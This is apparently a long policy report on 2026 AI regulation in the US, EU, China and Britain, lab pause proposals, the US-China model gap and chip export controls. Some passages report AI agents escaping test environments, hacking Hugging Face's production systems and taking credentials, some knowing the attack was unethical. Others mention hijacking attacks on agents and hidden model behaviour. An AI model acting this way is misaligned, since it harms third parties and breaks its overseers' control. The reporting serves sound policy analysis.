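State legislatures have been more willing to write duties into law, and Trump has tried to stop them. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal state laws by order, and as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes, this order does not by itself invalidate any. Trump instead directed federal officials to put pressure on states through lawsuits and federal funding.

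Attorney General Pam Bondi set up an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state laws in federal court. Its lawyers can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it (preemption). The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. According to Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*, the list had to include any law that makes models alter truthful outputs, or that may violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information.

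The order's funding clause, published in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, requires agencies to examine whether they can attach a condition to their discretionary grants. A state would have to refrain from passing conflicting AI laws or, if it already had one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant. The order threatens states with lost funds and legal costs but places no requirements on AI companies.

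Bondi's task force had filed no lawsuits when Baker Botts reviewed the order ahead of the March deadlines. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which requires developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care against discrimination. xAI objected that the law covered its model development even though the company has no offices in Colorado. The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. Three days later the court granted a joint motion to suspend enforcement, about two months before the law was due to take effect. This account comes from the blog of Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, which calls the department's request the first concrete federal action against a state AI law under the order. The suspension gave the administration a delay but no ruling that Colorado had exceeded its powers, which it could have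 used against other states.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly regulating AI despite federal opposition. California's frontier transparency law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each. Resistance also comes from Trump's own party. The Next Web (2026) describes a Republican state legislator whose bill covered only developers that train models with at least 10^26 operations, and capped the penalty at $1 million. The White House still fought it hard. The legislator replied that states' rights matter most when a fellow Republican is president, because defending them then shows the principle isn't partisan.

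State of AI's *Federal vs State AI Regulation*, Benaich's tracking page, notes that Congress could settle the dispute by passing a federal AI statute with an explicit preemption clause. Congress has twice declined to do so. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), supporters put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Congress then left a similar moratorium out of the annual defence bill. Trump signed his order within weeks of that second failure, and it looks like a substitute for a law he couldn't get.

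Two bills would affect companies more. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, and those that refuse would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Remote Access Security Act could give any future order like the June directive a firmer legal basis, which matters for Benaich's argument.

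### The EU's powers and its first targets

The penalties in Europe's AI Act are far larger than California's. Since August 2025, the Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models who put them on the European market, wherever they are based. They must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents.

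For the first year, the European Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, and could lose more than that if it were shut out of the European market.

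The Commission may use these powers first on OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, via Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Officials had reportedly asked each company by mid-October how it contained and tested its models. The Next Web reported that step under the headline *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), but if Bloomberg is right, no formal investigation had begun seven weeks later.

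The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the escaped test agents. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into another company's live systems are plainly operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer arranges to try out a system for its intended purpose, and an accident does not fit that description well. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same weaknesses affected models already on sale in Europe.

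Neither the Commission nor any member state could do much for European customers when Washington cut off Fable 5. Under the Act, the Commission can itself cut those customers off by restricting a model it considers unsafe. This power is useful to Europe in a negotiation, but the Act gives no one a right to be supplied.

### Plans in Beijing and London

On 3 November China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng's *China fits AI with a “safety valve”* (2026) reported. The announcement includes no duties for companies and no penalties. Legislation may take time, since the State Council put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in both 2023 and 2024 without producing one.

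Chinese companies already operate under binding rules, though. Measures in force since August 2023 apply to generative AI services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and officials can order a provider to suspend a service. Standards for the whole life cycle would go further if they also covered how labs train a model and what it does inside the company, where American labs have had their worst incidents. The November plan does not specify whether the standards will cover these stages.

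Britain has proposed an international text on AI before writing a domestic one. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

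A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. That sequence has some logic, since British law alone cannot do much about models that companies train in California or Hangzhou. It also postpones the bill, which is the only part that could carry a penalty. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce what its members sign.

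The American position is a further obstacle. According to Wiley's summary, Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. Burnham could perhaps get the US to agree to a statement of principles, but the independent checks will be harder to obtain because someone has to carry them out.

### What Trump and Xi put in writing

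Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After their September summit, the US government announced a regular dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These commitments are modest, but outsiders can check whether officials meet.

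The November meeting in Shenzhen produced grander statements but less in writing. Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to China's official account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke reports both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump's remark could refer to almost any measure, and China's phrase is a principle that specifies no action. The two statements are compatible, but they don't show that the leaders agreed on the same thing.

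Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but China has not publicly committed to his version, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to having designed the system.

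An earlier meeting produced a firmer result. After Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, the White House reported in writing that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement had no enforcement mechanism either, but it covered a specific decision, and either side could later quote it to the other.

### Pauses and pacing

None of these governments has a rule for when a lab must stop training a more capable model. Labs have sometimes stopped voluntarily, and the best-known case came after OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Benaich's summary of OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained access to credentials and internal data, and downloaded four private repositories. METR and Redwood, two research groups that study AI risk, found that about 700 agents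 had joined in after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible. Some took part even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their remit.

OpenAI disclosed afterwards that it had paused frontier work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Anthropic described rollbacks and pauses to selected research. Benaich notes that the pauses differed in scope and in the conditions for restarting, as one would expect when each company sets its own terms.

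In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since said he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds ever better AI without limits (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

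Benaich left open who can require a pause, what permits a restart, and how anyone verifies compliance. Two detailed proposals from the weeks after he published answer these questions differently.

Amodei would let the government require a pause, though he opposes a general one. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law for frontier labs with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and official authority to block risky training. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs themselves agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise those limits over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). An agreement among labs could start sooner than a law, but a company can leave it when a rival pulls ahead. Neither plan would by itself bind a lab in China.

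On when to restart, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. A fixed wait is easy to enforce and gives testers time, but it may end before they have learned what they need to know. Altman and Brockman would let a lab go past each limit once it had shown adequate safeguards. This ties the restart to the danger itself, but makes the decision depend on who judges the safeguards.

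They disagree most about verification. Amodei wants evaluators working inside the labs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. An inspector could compare a single number across companies far more easily than a safety argument. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is awkward for OpenAI, which paused its reinforcement learning work after the Hugging Face attack. Kaplan nonetheless published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate.

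Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some basis. Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and a slower race benefits whichever lab is ahead. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, so its executives have a great deal to protect. But the duties would fall on frontier labs, including Anthropic, and the waiting period would delay its own next model. Sacks's objection is a good reason to have someone other than the labs draft the details, but it leaves Benaich's questions unanswered. The self-policing that Sacks praised in September gives the labs even more influence over the rules.

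### From text to enforcement

Official texts are good evidence of what a government says it wants and what the law allows it to do, but much weaker evidence of what officials will enforce. Federal agencies have complied unevenly even with the superintelligence order, which requires little and applies only to the president's own administration. Giella reported on 6 December that some agencies were still writing "AI" more than nine weeks after Trump signed the order, although Trump had called people who don't use the new term "the enemy".

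The opposite error is also possible. In June, Lutnick used export law in a way that the Commerce Department's published opinions gave little reason to expect. In Colorado, the administration's order could not invalidate the state law, but it still led to enforcement being suspended, because a company had sued and the Justice Department stepped in.

The next test will be in Europe, where the Commission has the clearest mandate of any authority mentioned here and two cases in which the companies have already admitted what happened. But it would be acting against firms whose models European businesses want, in the same year that Brussels asked Washington to restore access to one of those models.

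## How far apart American and Chinese models are

When the US government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, how much they lost depended on the next best model they could get. For anyone who wants a strong model that American officials can't shut off, the next best is now usually Chinese.

None of the three labs that Benaich places at the frontier is Chinese. When he published, Anthropic led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, and Google led Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. His most striking evidence of Chinese strength is that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in after commercial American models had refused its requests. The Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had released GLM-5.2 in June.

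Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 because it did not refuse the work, so the episode shows that the model was good enough for serious forensics but not that it matched the American models. Government tests from July help explain why it complied. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. This helps defenders, but it also helps attackers who don't state their purpose.

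### Two kinds of score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with checkable answers, such as answering science questions or fixing faults in real software. Testers run each model on the tasks and record how many it solves. An index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. To produce its index, CAISI jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. On its scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

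Benchmarks have several flaws. Questions leak into training data, so a model may have seen the answers. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine popular tests, from 2% of one mathematics set to 42% of another. Once most good models score above 90%, a test's scores barely distinguish them.

Arena instead rates models by votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena then calculates ratings from many such votes, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. The ratings reflect whether people like an answer, which fixed tests don't measure, but visitors can't easily judge whether a long program will keep working. Labs can also tune models to the site. Stanford HAI describes research suggesting that labs can raise their rank without a matching gain in general ability by trying out several private variants or training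 on Arena-style conversations.

### What a 39-point lead means

Stanford HAI's chart of Arena ratings for March 2026 gives 1,503 to the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 1,464 to the top Chinese one, Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview. The Elo formula from chess turns the difference between two ratings, D, into the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is 39, so 10 to the power of −39/400 is about 0.80. Dividing 1 by 1.80 gives about 0.56, which means that, leaving ties aside, voters would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. According to Fortune (2026), the top American model had more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and its Chinese counterpart had fewer than 1,000. For that gap, the same formula gives the American model a chance of at least 85%.

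Press reports often express the 39-point lead as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage means little because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the American model would still win 56% of votes, but its percentage lead would shrink to 1.6%.

Some summaries of the Index give a gap of 25 points instead, but that figure compares companies, not countries. Stanford HAI wrote that four companies were within 25 points of one another, then listed six in the next sentence, from Anthropic at 1,503 down to DeepSeek at 1,424. Only the top four (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) fit, with a spread of 22 points, and all of them are American. *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, a summary from the United Nations University, applies the 25-point figure to all six. Alibaba was 54 points behind Anthropic and DeepSeek was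 79 behind, and neither had the best Chinese model on the chart.

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) is also inconsistent about who has led. Its text says American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, but the caption to the chart says American models led throughout. In the chart's data for February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1, a gap so small that voters would prefer each model about half the time. Ratings shift as votes arrive, so DeepSeek may well have led the live table for a time without leading in the data that Stanford exported later.

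### The lag in months

Testers measure the lag in months by finding the American model that a new Chinese model matches, then counting the time between the two release dates.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That second comparison doesn't separate models by country, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese.

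CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, as percentages, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
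| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

PortBench shows a gap in software, though the first two rows alone would suggest that China had caught up. It is probably the most informative row for software, because CAISI wrote the test and keeps it private, so no lab could have trained on the answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed the model between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. However, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the same model reached first place in a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task on its own.

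*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, cites figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. Its analysts measure the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage of performance, and put it at 9% in May and 6% in June. The gap fell to about 3%, the lowest on record, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months, or roughly one generation of models. Zhang gives no method, and his figure is lower than any of the measured ones.

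In July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which made Benaich's three-lab frontier look less clear-cut. Within a day, the model ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI and ahead of every Google model. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) counted Moonshot's own test results in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks but Fable 5 on only 12.

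Chinese labs have moved fastest in cyber tasks. In a joint report published in November, House committee chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino wrote that an American frontier developer had tested Z.ai's newest open-weight model in September and found that it could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview (House Homeland Security and China Select Committees, 2026). Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In CAISI's July tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview. The chairmen conclude that the usual assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity.

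Other estimates fall in or near the same range. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its four-month figure from a Mozilla report. The think tank CNAS gave 3 to 12 months in *Red Lines*, which Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translated into Chinese. Across 2026, the tests that state their method show a gap of roughly four to eight months, with cyber near the lower end.

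### Why both headlines can be true

Stanford HAI's claim that the gap has "effectively closed" and CAISI's figure of a six-month lag are close to the same finding. Claims that the gap has closed usually refer to the difference in scores on one day, which the Arena data allow us to convert roughly into months. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a gap of 39 points is worth about five months.

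The conversion also explains why a small score gap can hide a long lag. When all models score near full marks on a test, the leaders can't improve much further, and a follower can match their scores long after they reached them. On a test where scores are far from the maximum, a few months of progress produce a wide gap, as the PortBench row suggests.

The gap also depends on the kind of work. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a June comparison based mainly on downloads and developers' experience, rates Chinese models close to level, or ahead, in Chinese conversation, document reading, short video and small models that run on a home computer. It found that they still fell behind when a task ran for hours, touched many files or needed repeated use of tools, because they lost track of information or got stuck. It predicts that Chinese labs will need another one to two years to catch up in that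 kind of coding. A company can treat the gap as closed for summarising customer emails, but probably not for having an agent maintain its software over a weekend.

Comparisons of publicly available models may also understate the American lead. American labs have kept some of their strongest systems from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, while Chinese labs that publish their weights usually release their best models.

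### Who uses the Chinese models

American businesses have found Chinese models good enough to use. The chairmen examined three such companies, which IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

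Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Chinese models are used, and three companies chosen as examples are not enough to estimate it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the chairmen describing the cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive".

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports that Chinese models accounted for 44% of downloads of popular new open models on Hugging Face in 2025, and American models for 28%. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the month to early October 2026. It handled about 85 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

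Neither count measures the whole market. One automated system can download the same file thousands of times, and OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, which favors Chinese models. CNAS found them up to 17 times cheaper there than comparable American ones. Large customers of Anthropic or OpenAI often buy directly, so their use doesn't appear in the data. The evidence supports a Chinese lead in open-weight models, but not in AI use overall.

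### Does openness bring influence?

Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that models with free weights and low prices attract users, who adapt and improve them, and that the better models then attract more users. By March developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that America's bet on frontier models may be losing ground to these cheaper models.

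The chairmen also cite evidence that Beijing wants this result. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote about cheap exports that bind users to Chinese technology. The House report compares the trend to Huawei, whose equipment American phone carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment.

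The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it looks. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model inside a larger system, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working whatever Beijing decides, so open weights are a poor tool for sudden pressure. If Beijing restricted Qwen, Airbnb would lose only future versions, whereas customers of Fable 5 lost the whole service in an evening.

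China could still use its models to apply gradual pressure. If they improve as fast as they did in 2026, a company stuck with last year's version would soon fall behind. The chairmen report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. China would then have leverage over future supply, much as the United States has with chips.

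### The security objection

A developer can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and sell it in another product, as Anysphere did, and the buyer may never learn where the model came from. The chairmen warn that such a model keeps behaviour from its original training that ordinary tests may miss. They want an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

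The chairmen concede that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against hijacking attacks, in which text planted in an email or document gives an agent false orders. No publicly known attack succeeded, and the model resisted new attacks longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American closed models. These tests measure whether outsiders can mislead the model, but they don't show whether its maker built in hidden behaviour that appears only in rare conditions.

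The other worry is misuse. The chairmen say anyone with the weights can strip out a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. They cite public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A ban on Chinese models in American offices would not prevent this, since criminals can already download the weights. It might even leave defenders worse off if American suppliers kept blocking requests like Hugging Face's.

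While the inquiry was still under way, Chinese state media published *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026), in which industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The point about cost is fair, and the chairmen partly concede it. According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, because companies adopt the Chinese models for being cheap, easy to customise and effective.

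### Did Chinese labs copy?

American politicians attribute China's progress to distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees accused Chinese labs of "large-scale theft" by this method. The committees consulted frontier developers for their November report. It cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers collecting American models' answers through fake accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from.

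The chairmen also attribute much of China's apparent progress to this copying. But evidence that a lab collected answers from American models does not show how much those answers improved its own model. To determine that, investigators would need to know what else the lab used in training and, ideally, compare the model with one trained without those answers. Part of the committees' evidence is also classified, so outsiders cannot assess it.

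Chinese accounts give more credit to engineering. Zhang points to efficiency and open-source development, and Bloomberg Intelligence also says Chinese firms get more out of less computing power. These explanations don't rule out copying. Tang Jie, another Tsinghua professor, told China Daily that the country needs more breakthroughs of its own and fewer improvements on existing approaches, which is a general criticism of imitation rather than an admission of fraud. The Global Times' experts call the House inquiry political, but that claim is about the chairmen's motives and doesn't answer the allegation about fake accounts.

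Anysphere, an American company, also built a product on the work of Moonshot, a Chinese lab. But Moonshot had published its weights for others to use, while the American labs had not offered their models' answers as training material for rivals.

Chinese labs could lag by a steady several months because they wait for each American release and learn from it, or simply because they are short of chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, and named both a crackdown on distillation and export controls among the causes. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

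## What chip export controls have done

Chip export controls can hold back a Chinese lab only by limiting its compute, so any effect should appear there first. Benaich concluded in 2024 that American sanctions had done little to stop Chinese labs from building capable models. His website, State of AI, lists export controls and chip access among its topics, but the 2026 launch essay does not cover them, so this section tests his 2024 conclusion. Since then, the US government has tightened the rules, loosened them and tightened them again, and researchers have produced much better data on who has the chips.

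### What needs a licence

BIS, the Commerce Department office behind the June directive, rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporting a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or above. Weaker chips can need one too if they pack a lot of performance into a small area of silicon, because a buyer could otherwise wire many small chips together and get the same result.

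Under a licence requirement, exporters can still sell a chip if officials approve their application. Their chances depend heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, which rarely happens. Case-by-case review has no default answer, so officials consider the buyer, the intended use and any safeguards. The Commerce Department can therefore open a market worth billions of dollars by moving a chip from presumed denial to case-by-case review, without changing the threshold.

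Until November 2026 the rules mostly controlled where a chip was, not who was using it. A Chinese company could not buy H100s for a data centre in Shanghai, but it could rent them in Malaysia. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* described such rentals as generally permitted, subject to end-use rules and sanctions screening. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that there was no cap per customer even on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and estimates that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million H100s. The range is wide because cloud providers don't publish the true figure and, as far as the author knows, don't give it to the US government either.

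### Four years of changes

- October 2022: The Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips above set levels of computing power and connection speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.
- October 2023: The department dropped the connection-speed test and so caught both chips. Nvidia then sold China the H20, a weaker chip that stayed under the new limits.
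- January 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which capped imports of advanced chips for most of the world. A country in the middle tier, which ran from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import a total TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains.
- April 2025: The Trump administration required a licence for the H20.
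- May 2025: The Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Framework, days before companies had to start complying.
- July 2025: Washington lifted the restriction on the H20. China then restricted imports of the chip itself.
- January 2026: The department moved chips of the H200's class from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which lets in the H200 but keeps out Blackwell. Exporters may send China no more than half the volume of a chip that they sell in the United States.
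- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies.

The rule that took effect on 19 November closes the largest legal gap, at least on paper. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a licence requirement for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS attached the licence requirement to the hardware and its use, so the rule seems not to depend on the argument that logging in to a server is itself an export, which the bureau's own opinions had rejected for cloud software.

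BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The Diffusion Framework had also restricted exports to third countries, but it set a quota for most of the world instead of requiring licences for five named countries.

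In its press release, BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Agencies do not usually introduce their own regulations this way. The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, was by then under pressure in Congress over its handling of Nvidia.

Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, as The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported on 26 November. Cloud providers have 90 days to get licences, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*. Nobody will be able to measure the rule's effect before 2027.

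### How much compute China has

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI both divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations by that of an H100. This measure ignores memory and software, so it somewhat overstates the performance of Chinese chips.

Epoch AI's database of chip imports combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips ended up. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. As a rough check, the group estimates in its smuggling study that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's compute and about a third of China's at the end of 2025, which implies a Chinese share of about 9%. The agreement lends the estimates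 some support, though Epoch AI produced both.

The same gap is visible at a single site, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. Two Epoch AI researchers studied it in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units, because the electricity a chip uses leaves the building as heat. The units could cool 286 megawatts of computing equipment in four buildings. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour over a cooling tower suggested that three of the buildings were in use. The fourth was still being fitted out.

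To convert the campus's power into a chip count, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed a four-month delay between sale and installation. They estimated that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the campus has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Much of the uncertainty comes from the mix of chips, which is inferred, whereas the buildings and cooling towers are visible.

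Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity even at the top of that interval. Epoch AI's public directory entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, projects 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The campus has land, electricity and room for more buildings, so chips seem to be the scarcer input.

### What Huawei can make

American export rules hold back Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, by restricting its access to chipmaking equipment and memory. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

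Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

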